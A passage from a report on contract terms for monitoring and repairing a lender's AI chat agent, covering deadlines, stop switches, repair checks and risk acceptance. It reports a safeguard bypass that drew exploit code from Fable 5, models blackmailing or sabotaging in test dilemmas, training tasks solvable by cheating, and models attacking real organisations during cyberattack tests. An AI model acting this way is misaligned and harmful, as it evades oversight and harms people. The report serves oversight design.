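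CISA's directive of November 2021 set up a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. By default, agencies had two weeks to deal with recent flaws and six months for those identified before 2021. CISA can set other dates, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day for a flaw in a Citrix product that many organisations use for remote access. If no repair is available, the agency has to stop using the product. This rule is useful for AI as well, because it means a client can't use the lack of a patch as a reason to leave people exposed.

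### Whether deadlines speed repair

A researcher's deadline has force because the researcher can publish the flaw once it passes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus to compare how long software makers took to release patches before and after a flaw became public. Publication raised the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

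To illustrate the size of that effect, if makers had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day, half would have released one after about 69 days. If the chance were 2.5%, half would have done so after about 27 days. The flaws that became public may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture, although the result also held in a second dataset. The study covers the early 2000s and measures when makers released patches, not when customers installed them.

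Project Zero's own figures, published in 2022, also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes. Software makers fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Their average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so other changes, such as larger security teams, could explain the improvement. Under the same deadline, Linux kernel developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83, which suggests that a maker's staff and release schedule matter at least as much as the deadline.

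Evidence on the government's catalogue is harder to interpret. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning their systems from outside, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for other flaws. Most of those organisations were not required to meet the catalogue's dates, and may have acted faster because they learned from the catalogue that attackers were using the flaw. Federal agencies, which are required to meet the dates, were over 50% more likely to do so, but they differ from private companies in many other ways.

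None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, and none covers AI systems. They make it likely that a deadline speeds repair when missing it has a consequence the maker cares about. A hired monitor has usually promised confidentiality and cannot threaten to publish, so the contract must set some other consequence for a missed deadline. The studies also did not examine interim measures, which in the lender's case prevent far more harm than a faster repair would.

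### When the repair means retraining

A software engineer who has found a faulty line of code can often estimate how long it will take to correct. Retraining a model, for example to stop it leaving out a condition in answers about hardship, is harder to estimate because developers learn only from tests afterwards whether it worked, and they may have to start again.

If each repair attempt takes ten days and has an even chance of success, the repair takes 20 days on average. But the fault will still be there after 30 days one time in eight, and after 60 days one time in 64. No fixed deadline suits both quick and slow repairs, because one that the engineers can nearly always meet is too late to put any pressure on them, while one based on the average will leave them in breach a quarter of the time.

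A contract can address this with a retraining window, a set period in which the party that controls the model retrains and tests it. The window should end with a decision, since the engineers cannot promise that retraining will work. A 30-day window might require test results after each attempt and, on the last day, a choice between starting a second window, switching to a different model, and permanently withdrawing the affected function. The contract also needs to define success before the work begins. For the lender, that could be fewer than one false answer in 100 hardship conversations, with no increase in errors elsewhere.

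The lender cannot order its supplier to retrain the model, and a supplier with thousands of customers will probably release a new version on its own schedule. The lender's deadline should therefore depend on where the fault is. The lender can correct a prompt, a document or a permission within the 14 days allowed for a serious finding. If the fault is in the model, the lender could have the same 14 days to find a workaround, such as a filter or another model, while it waits for the supplier to fix the model.

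A fallback model is a second model, or an earlier version of the first, that the client has tested and can switch to. It can make the agent safer within hours, but it rarely stops all the harm. If the lender's fallback gets one hardship answer in 60 wrong, it still gives ten false answers a day. If the lender switched one day after notice and repaired the main model 13 days later, 100 × (3 + 1) + 10 × 13 = 530 borrowers would be affected, compared with 400 if staff took over. That exceeds the limit of 500, though the fallback would save the lender about 150 staff hours a day. The lender could also use staff for the first few days and the fallback afterwards.

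The lender has to have a fallback ready before a finding arrives. Otherwise, it will have to find a second model and test it against its hardship policy while borrowers wait. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, so the lender should test its fallback again whenever it changes its policy documents or the supplier announces a withdrawal date.

A duty to restrict is the simplest of these terms. The client must remove the faulty function from the system by a fixed time and not restore it until a check succeeds. The number of borrowers affected is then 400, even if the engineers need several attempts and the retraining takes 60 days instead of 10.

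The lender then bears the cost of uncertainty, because it pays the staff for as long as the repair lasts. That seems fair, since it chose to use a model it cannot repair to serve people in financial difficulty. But a client with no staff to take over would have to withdraw the service, and borrowers who need an answer at night might be worse off without one.

### Fixed dates or a reasonable time

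Lawyers often avoid choosing a number by requiring a party to act within a "reasonable time". English law generally implies this requirement into a contract for services that sets no date, and what counts as reasonable depends on the facts. The standard suits work whose duration nobody can predict. A client that had retrained a model four times in good faith would not be in breach, but one that had not started after a week might be.

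Somebody has to decide what was reasonable, usually after the harm. The monitor cannot know on day five whether the lender is late. The owner cannot tell the finance department that staff must take over by tomorrow, because the contract does not require it. If the dispute reaches a court, a judge will assess the choice knowing how many borrowers lost money, which makes the outcome unpredictable for the lender too.

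A fixed date avoids that argument, and both sides can put it in their calendars. But a team that has to finish by day 14 may install a crude repair, such as the strict warning that makes the agent mishandle other conversations. A client negotiating the contract will ask for dates that it can always meet. People may also use all the time allowed, so that a repair that could take two days takes 14.

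The choice between a fixed date and a reasonable time depends on how well the client can predict the work. A fixed date is right for acknowledging a finding and passing hardship questions to staff, because both take a known amount of time and neither requires anyone to understand the cause. It also works for the check, because the parties can agree on the number of conversations in advance. Repairs to prompts and documents are nearly as predictable. Retraining is harder to predict, so a reasonable time is more honest, provided that an interim measure is working and the contract sets some intermediate dates.

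For a fault in the model, the lender might owe a written plan seven days after notice and a progress report every two weeks. The monitor would give a signed opinion on the plan, as an IVO would under the federal bills. The reasonable time would end on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after notice. On that date the lender would have to permanently stop the agent from answering hardship questions, switch to another model that has passed the check, or have its senior officer sign a risk acceptance. The risk acceptance should state how many false answers a day the lender expects to give, so that the officer sees the number.

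## Restricting or stopping the system before it is repaired

If the lender has one day to limit a serious fault, it should already know how. It can choose its interim measures before any finding arrives, try them on a test copy of the agent, and decide who may apply them.

### From blocking one topic to shutting down

| Measure | What it needs | Who normally holds the means | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
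| Block one topic | A filter that recognises hardship questions, and staff to answer them | Lender's AI team and customer service managers | Questions the filter misses |
| Add human review | A hold on each draft answer until an employee approves it | Lender's web team and customer service managers | Errors the reviewers overlook |
| Remove a tool permission | A separate permission for each thing the agent can do | Lender's IT department | False answers |
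| Roll back | Saved copies of the earlier prompt, documents and settings, and an earlier model that still runs | Lender's AI and credit policy teams; the supplier, for the model | Faults the earlier version also had |
| Run in shadow mode | A copy of each conversation for the agent, a block on its replies and actions, and staff to answer | Lender's AI team and IT department | The full cost of staff |
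| Shut down | A switch, a list of the agent's unfinished tasks, and another way for borrowers to get help | Lender's web team and IT department; the supplier can stop the model | Whatever the agent has already done |

A filter that blocks a topic also makes mistakes. If it misses 5% of hardship questions, about five borrowers a day still receive false answers. If it also diverts 1% of the other 19,400 conversations, staff must handle 194 more, which adds about a third to their 150 hours of work.

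Human review costs less. Reviewers would need 50 hours a day at five minutes a conversation. But they have to know the hardship policy, and they may start approving drafts without reading them, as staff may have done with the chest X-ray tools in the British study. Removing the agent's permission to open hardship requests stops it from signing up borrowers who agreed because of a false answer, but it doesn't stop the false answers.

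A rollback is the obvious thing to try for this fault. The monitor found no false answers in 210 hardship conversations in the week before release 41, so the earlier release probably gave fewer than nine a day. But if the supplier updated the rented model on the day of release 41, restoring the lender's old prompt may change nothing. The lender could roll back and keep hardship questions with staff until the monitor has read a day or two of the restored agent's answers in shadow mode.

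*Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a guide to contract terms by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a clause for shadow mode, in which the agent runs alongside the staff without affecting live decisions until tests validate it. Borrowers are as safe as if the agent were off, and the engineers still learn how it would have answered. The evidence is imperfect because the borrower replies to the employee's answer and not the agent's, so after the first exchange the agent is responding to a conversation it would not have had.

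Shutting down an agent completely is difficult. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt running systems, identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different companies often control these. Stopping the model does not stop instructions it has already issued, and a program that loses one tool may try another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. None of these steps recalls a message or reverses a payment. If the lender closes its chat window, someone still has to find and check the hardship requests that the agent opened.

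### How sure the lender needs to be

The lender may have to act before it knows whether the finding is right. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $32, including supervision and office costs, so that blocking the hardship topic costs 150 × $32 = $4,800 a day. Suppose also that each false answer costs a borrower $200 on average. With 100 false answers a day, the block prevents $20,000 a day in losses if the finding is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Blocking pays when

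probability that the finding is right × $20,000 > $4,800

which means a probability above 4,800 ÷ 20,000, or 24%. The threshold is low because an unnecessary block wastes $4,800, while leaving a real fault alone costs a net $15,200.

The lender can therefore block the topic while it still doubts the finding. It can use the monitor's record to estimate how likely the finding is to be right. If eight of the last ten findings proved right, 80% is a reasonable starting point. If the monitor is new, an employee could compare the five conversations in the first day's finding with the hardship policy in perhaps half an hour.

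The threshold is lower when the fault is larger. After one day of sampling, the true number of false answers could be anywhere from 45 to 200 a day. At 45, the daily loss is $9,000 and the threshold rises to 53%, while at 200 the threshold falls to 12%.

It depends even more on whose losses the lender counts. If the lender counts only the $40 of each borrower's $200 loss that reaches it through complaints and compensation, it will estimate the daily loss at $4,000 and conclude that blocking always costs more than it saves, even when it is certain of the fault. The contract should therefore fix the loss per borrower in advance, and the head of risk can choose that figure along with the limits on harm.

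By the same calculation, a full shutdown would cost the lender eight times the loss. Staff would have to take over all 20,000 daily conversations at 15 minutes each, which is 5,000 hours of work for more than 600 people, at $160,000 a day. A shutdown makes sense if the agent is leaking account details or if nobody can tell which conversations the fault affects.

Averages are a poor guide to rare, extreme harms, and $200 matters more to a borrower who has already missed a payment than to the lender. The lender can account for both by raising the loss figure, which lowers the threshold. Because the lender can lift the block as quickly as it imposed it, it can also recalculate each day as the monitor reads more conversations.

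### Who may act

Many contracts let only the client restrict the system. The client knows its customers, and the law usually holds it responsible. It can also foresee side effects that a monitor would miss, for example when a payment holiday starting the next day will triple the number of calls. This arrangement avoids giving an outside company access to a live system, but it can delay action. If the finding arrives at six on a Friday evening and nobody acts until nine on Monday morning, about 260 borrowers receive false answers.

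Alternatively, the client can approve a short list of actions in advance and let the monitor take them. Companies that watch clients' computer networks often have this kind of permission to cut an infected laptop off from the network at night without waking anyone, because the action is narrow and easy to undo and a delay could do a lot of damage. Passing hardship questions to staff meets the same conditions, provided that staff are on duty or the agent can promise a call back.

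The contract should define each action and its trigger. For the lender, it might let the monitor switch hardship questions to staff if the monitor's own people have confirmed three false answers among the day's 30 sampled conversations and neither the owner nor the deputy has responded within four hours of a phone call. If the agent normally gets one hardship answer in 100 wrong, the sample would reach three false answers by chance on about one day in 300. With the real fault, which makes one answer in six wrong, it would reach three on about 90% of days. Under this rule, the weekend total falls from 260 borrowers to about 17.

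The monitor needs a login that can turn on this setting and do nothing else. The lender should build the setting, because a monitor that installs its own filter may take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act. Perez adds that the agent must be unable to disable the stop mechanism, and that stop commands need authentication because an attacker could hijack a system that obeys any plausible request.

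The arrangement that gives the monitor the most authority lets it stop the system. This is useful when the client hesitates to interrupt a profitable product, or when a fault spreads too quickly for the monitor to call the client first. Since the monitor does not earn money from the system, it has less reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it.

There are two serious objections to letting the monitor stop the agent. First, the monitor becomes part of the operation it is supposed to assess. It must later judge whether the fault was real and whether the repair worked, and an honest answer might show that its own stop was a mistake. Second, it takes on liability whether or not it acts, because the client may sue over an unnecessary stop and injured borrowers may ask why the monitor did not stop the agent. If it fears the borrowers' claims more, it will stop the agent too often, and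 if it fears the client's more, it will act no faster than the client.

A monitor without a switch is hardly independent either, since it relies on the client's goodwill to get anything done. But a right to escalate is a better remedy than a switch, because it does not require the monitor to run the client's business. The objections to a switch also matter less for narrow, reversible actions with a trigger that both sides wrote down, because the monitor is then applying a rule, and the lender can check whether it did so correctly. Advance approval of a few such actions therefore seems best for a company that reads logs. An assurer should not hold a switch, because other people rely on its certificate.

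Under either arrangement, the client should keep its own power to suspend the system. Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees, and terms that require the vendor to pause or retrain a model even when it is technically "available". A lender that bought its agent would need both, because otherwise the vendor could cite perfect uptime while the agent misinformed a hundred people a day.

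### How often anyone stops a harmful system

People may not use a stop switch even when one is available. Perez gives the example of a man who fell on a Boston-area station escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

To see how often people stop AI systems, Perez studied the 1,480 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately coded the other 1,400 for what stopped the system, if anything, and what could have. Perez settled disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases personally. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

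The system was not stopped in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. Among the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut it off in 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, people lacked either the legal or institutional authority to require a stop or the technology to carry one out.

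| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

For systems that act on their own over several steps, the missing piece was technology in 30 of 35 cases, mostly vehicles and robots.

The 80% figure describes the archive well, and Perez's alternative way of settling the disputed cases raises it to about 86%. It is a weaker guide to AI failures in general, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. The coding rules also do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete, so in some incidents coded "no stop" there was nothing left to interrupt.

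The division between lacking authority and lacking technology is less reliable. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed five. There is no agreement figure for this division. The coding rules classify deepfakes and similar content as cases where legal authority was lacking, though one could reasonably say that nobody has the technology to screen them reliably.

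As in the 340 cases, the lender has both the right and the means to take hardship questions away from its agent. A contract can help by naming who must do so and when. Such a clause would do much less for a robot that has no working way to detect a child in its path.

### Stop buttons in law

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

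Only three of the seven provide for halting a running system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system may press the button, but public authorities may not. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

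The other four apply to a service or its use. China's 2023 rules require a provider to stop generating illegal content. Its 2026 rules for humanlike chatbots require a provider to limit or stop the service and keep the records if it discovers a major security threat. Korea's newer AI act lets a minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

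The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after an incident of a kind the bill defines, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. Congress has not passed the bill. None of these rules would require the lender to stop its agent from misstating interest.

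### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a stop without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had asked for its feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models. It had no reliable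 way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

Officials say the order followed a long decline in trust. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, they recall approving 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learning that about 50 more had it and waiting days for the names. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. An official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and thought there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the same complaint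 about the company's response.

People close to Anthropic dispute most of this. One told Politico that the White House set a 90-minute deadline, gave no details of the threat and never asked the company to work with it. Another denied that Anthropic had withheld the name of a partner with access to Mythos. A person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before release. According to the same article, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, but export control experts doubted that the law covers models people use remotely.

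Much of both accounts comes from unnamed people, and the government has not published its evidence. Neither side seems to dispute that Amazon's technique worked, but they disagree about how much harm the stop prevented, which corresponds to the $20,000 in the lender's calculation. Anthropic argued that the stop prevented almost none, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That is good evidence about this one technique, but weaker evidence that no variation on it would reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. An official who feared such a variation could justify a stop even if the probability was low.

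Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, the same problem that the lender's filter causes for its other customers. The company reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

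Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The order covered foreign nationals, but the withdrawal affected every user because the only control available was a broad switch. The parties also had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

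### Conditions for restarting, and who signs

The letter of 12 June applied "until further notice". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that it explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern. The company's staff discussed the details with officials in meetings over the following days. An official told reporters that the government wanted a full account of who had received Mythos and stronger protections on Fable.

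Lutnick also signed the letter that ended the controls. It records that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

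Aviation regulators state the conditions for returning to service more clearly. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, with a directive listing the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying. In 2013, it grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires until airlines modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases, the FAA set no return date and did not wait for the accident investigation to finish. Perez found no AI rule that names who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

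The lender can write the aviation approach into its contract. Before hardship questions return to the agent, the lender would have to state which version it is restoring and what it changed, run that version in shadow mode, and pass the monitor's check of the repair. A large repair may need more. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a guide for justice agencies that use AI, calls for a full new assessment whenever an update changes a system's core functions or decision logic. Replacing the lender's model would probably require a new assessment, but correcting one sentence in a policy document would not.

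The restart can also be gradual. If the agent first takes 60 of the 600 daily hardship conversations and the fault remains, about ten borrowers a day receive false answers instead of 100. The contract should allow the monitor's trigger to restore the block at any time.

The owner should request the restart but not approve it alone, because the staff cost comes out of the owner's budget. The monitor signs a statement of what it tested and found. The senior officer, who can weigh that statement against the cost, signs the restart. If the monitor signed the restart, it would share responsibility for a decision about the lender's business and lose independence, just as it would if it controlled the switch. An officer who restarts the agent against the monitor's advice should sign a risk acceptance, because the risk is known.

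A block caused by a false alarm needs a quicker way to be lifted. If the monitor blocked the topic and the lender can show that the answers were correct, the two can lift the block together the same day. If they disagree, the senior officer decides. Staff keep handling the hardship questions until someone signs to lift the block.

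## Checking the repair and closing the finding

Somebody has to confirm that the repair works before hardship questions go back to the agent. The lender's engineers will probably report in good faith that it does. They changed the prompt and tested it on the 15 conversations in the monitor's finding, and all the answers are now correct.

This is weak evidence. Even if the 15 cases were a random sample, an agent that still misled one hardship customer in six would get through them without an error about 6% of the time. The engineers also had these cases in front of them while they wrote the new prompt. The owner has a reason to stop looking for errors, because it pays for 150 staff hours a day until the repair passes.

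### From reproducing the fault to watching live traffic

The monitor first puts a set of hardship questions to the old version, release 41, in a test copy and confirms that about one answer in six is still false. If release 41 now answers correctly, something other than the prompt has changed, perhaps the rented model or a policy document, and correct answers from the new version would not show whether the repair worked.

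The monitor should also ask each question from the finding several times. If a question draws a false answer half the time, the system has an even chance of passing one try but only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten in a row. For the same reason, the law firm Wiggin (2025) advises AI buyers to write thresholds into their contracts instead of one-off pass/fail tests.

Next, the monitor tests the repaired version on those questions and on new ones. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, another law firm's guide, recommends that a contract's tests cover common situations, rare ones with serious consequences, and inputs designed to make the system fail. It also recommends a written scoring guide and, for tools that look things up, a check that the answers are based on the documents. At the lender, the new questions might come from a borrower who has already missed two instalments, or from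 one who presses the agent to promise there will be no interest.

The repair may have worsened answers in the other 19,400 daily conversations, so the monitor asks both versions 600 ordinary questions and compares the answers. If the new version answers none of them worse than the old one, the monitor can be 95% confident that the repair worsens fewer than one in 200 conversations, or 97 a day. At roughly that rate, the repair would do as much damage as it prevents.

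Shadow mode can miss faults that appear only in real use, so the monitor keeps reading 30 hardship conversations a day after the restart. Three false answers in one day's sample can reopen the finding and restore the block.

A clean result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) issued a separate review of each version of the report. The lender's monitor should likewise name the release it tested, and test again when the model, the prompt or the hardship policy changes. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that retesting requires access as well as notice. The US government's purchasing clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers.

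If the repair passes and the lender has contacted the borrowers who received false answers, the parties can close the finding. If it fails, the finding stays open and the lender gets its five extra days.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the contract counts the repair as successful if fewer than 1% of hardship conversations contain a false answer. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations would all be correct is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. The monitor wants that chance to be at most 5%:

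0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299

About 300 clean conversations are therefore enough for 95% confidence. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the rate.) If the contract allows one failure, the condition becomes

0.99<sup>n</sup> + n × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>n−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

and the monitor needs about 475.

The longer test is worth considering because the shorter one rejects many good repairs.

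| True rate of false answers after the repair | Chance of passing with no failures in 300 | Chance of passing with at most one in 475 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A lender whose repair is only slightly better than the limit will usually fail either test, so its engineers should aim well below 1%. The monitor needs 10 hours to read 300 conversations at two minutes each, and about 16 hours to read 475. That is little compared with the 150 hours staff spend on hardship questions each day. To finish within the five days allowed for a serious finding, the monitor would have to read 60 or 95 conversations a day instead of its usual 30.

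The calculation assumes that the monitor draws the conversations at random from the kind of traffic the agent will face. Three hundred conversations from one quiet Tuesday may contain few of the questions that borrowers ask just before payday. It also assumes that the version does not change during the test and that the readers recognise every false answer. If they miss one in five, the monitor needs about 375 clean conversations instead of 300.

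Repeated attempts also make a pass less reliable. A repair that leaves the rate at exactly 1% passes one time in twenty, but if a lender submits five such repairs, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. The monitor should record every attempt and ask for a longer test after two or three failed repairs.

An agent that passes can still give up to six false answers a day, and it can pass even if it is always wrong for one small group. If it misleads every borrower with a joint loan, and they account for three of the 600 daily conversations, its overall rate of false answers is only 0.5%. The monitor has to test such groups separately.

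### Repairs that fit only the reported cases

Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas are the best evidence that a repair can fix the reported cases but miss the underlying fault. In the tests, a model had a goal it could pursue by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of test.

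In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that were built like the tests and always showed the assistant refusing to misbehave. This reduced the misbehavior rate only to 15%. Training on new answers in which the assistant was more likely to reason about its values before refusing reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

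Training on cases like the original tests looks like a successful repair on those tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit. A quite different dataset, one twenty-eighth the size, matched the improvement on the original tests and gave the best overall result on the audit. In it, a user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice.

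The same pattern appeared in a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training, though the two models also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

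These experiments involved one company's attempts to train a broad fault out of its own models, whereas the lender's engineers are editing a prompt to correct a fact. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as one particular way around a model's safeguards. If an out-of-date policy document caused the false hardship answers, correcting the document may fix them all. But if the agent tends to drop conditions from any long answer, a new instruction about interest on postponed instalments would fix the reported conversations but still leave borrowers misled about late fees.

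The monitor should therefore hold back some of its test cases. The lender needs examples to diagnose the fault, so the monitor can hand over all 15 false answers from the finding. It can keep a separate set of questions on hardship and related topics such as late fees. Both sides should agree on the scoring guide and the topics beforehand, so the lender knows what standard it has to meet. After a failed check, the monitor shows the lender the failures and replaces those questions with new ones, because the lender's engineers will write their next prompt around the questions they have seen.

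The lender may object to paying for tests it cannot see. It can ask a third person to confirm that the hidden questions fall within the agreed topics, and it can read all of them once the finding closes. The daily sample of live conversations also serves as a hidden test, since nobody knows in advance what borrowers will ask.

### Who may close a finding

A client that closes findings alone can act quickly and knows its own system best, but it also saves money by closing them early, and its staff may dismiss a correct warning in good faith. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its model training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for defects such as tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Repaired environments had to pass a new review before Anthropic used them again. But human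 reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated flags, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

If the monitor closes findings alone, its own interests influence the decision instead of the lender's budget. A monitor that charges for each recheck earns more while a finding stays open, and one that hopes to renew its contract may close a finding to please the client. A monitor may also be reluctant to admit that its original finding was wrong, and it does not pay the staff who answer hardship questions while it decides.

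Requiring both signatures removes some of these temptations, if each party signs for something it knows. The monitor signs a statement of which version it tested, on how many conversations, and with what result. Under the federal bills, an IVO would sign a similar opinion on a developer's corrective action. The client signs a statement that it has put the tested version into service, contacted the affected borrowers and accepted any remaining faults.

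Each party can then block the other. A contract can limit this by requiring the monitor to give written reasons within the five days allowed for the check, and by sending any remaining disagreement to the third person who settles severity levels. If the monitor misses that deadline, it could pay for the extra staff time.

Requiring two signatures to close a minor finding takes more effort than it is worth. The lender can close those findings itself, and the monitor can recheck one in ten, chosen at random. If the rechecks often fail, the lender loses the right to close findings alone for the next few months.

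### Accepting a known fault

Some faults are not worth repairing at once. Without a legitimate way to leave one in place, the lender would have a reason to dispute the finding or close it on a technicality. A risk acceptance lets the lender make that decision openly. Suppose the repaired agent no longer misstates interest, but in about 12 hardship conversations a day, or 2%, it still doesn't mention that there is a review after three months. The repair has failed the 1% test, and the engineers think that only the supplier's next model will fix the rest. The acceptance might read like this.

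| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | In about 12 hardship conversations a day, the agent omits the three-month review. |
| Signer | The senior officer above the owner, after written comments from the head of risk. |
| Reasons | The supplier expects to release its next model within eight weeks. Until then, staff would need 150 hours a day to prevent 12 omissions. |
| Expected harm | About 720 borrowers in 60 days. The limit for a moderate fault is 1,000. |
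| Expiry | After 60 days, with no automatic renewal. Hardship questions then go back to staff unless a repair has passed the check. |
| Conditions | The chat window shows the written terms of every arrangement. The acceptance ends early if the monitor finds ten omissions in a week's sample of 210. |
| Who is told | The owner, the credit policy team, the monitor, and any assurer whose certificate covers the agent. |

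As with a restart, the owner should not sign. If the rate stayed at 2%, ten omissions in a week would happen by chance about once in a hundred weeks, so the early ending is unlikely to be a false alarm. An assurer needs to know because others may rely on its certificate without knowing about the fault.

A client can put off a repair indefinitely by renewing its risk acceptance. Suppose each omission costs a borrower $20 and a repair that does not depend on the supplier would cost the lender $50,000. The fault costs borrowers $14,400 in each 60-day period, so an officer who compares that figure with the price of the repair will renew every time. By the end of the fourth period, borrowers will have lost $57,600, more than the price of the repair, although each renewal looked reasonable when it was made.

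Renewals can hide the number of people affected in the same way. Two periods of 720 borrowers each total 1,440, which is over the limit of 1,000 even though neither period is on its own. The count should therefore carry over from one acceptance to the next. A renewal should compare the cost of the repair with all the harm expected until the fault is gone, and someone more senior than the first signer should approve it. The head of risk should keep a list of every acceptance in force, because ten small ones together may make the agent unfit for the job.

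A signature cannot suspend a legal duty to correct the system. The borrowers have not agreed to anything either.

### When the fault is in the monitor's own work

The company Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and leading AI laboratories hire it before they release a model. In its tests, a model must break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, some models attacked real organisations instead.

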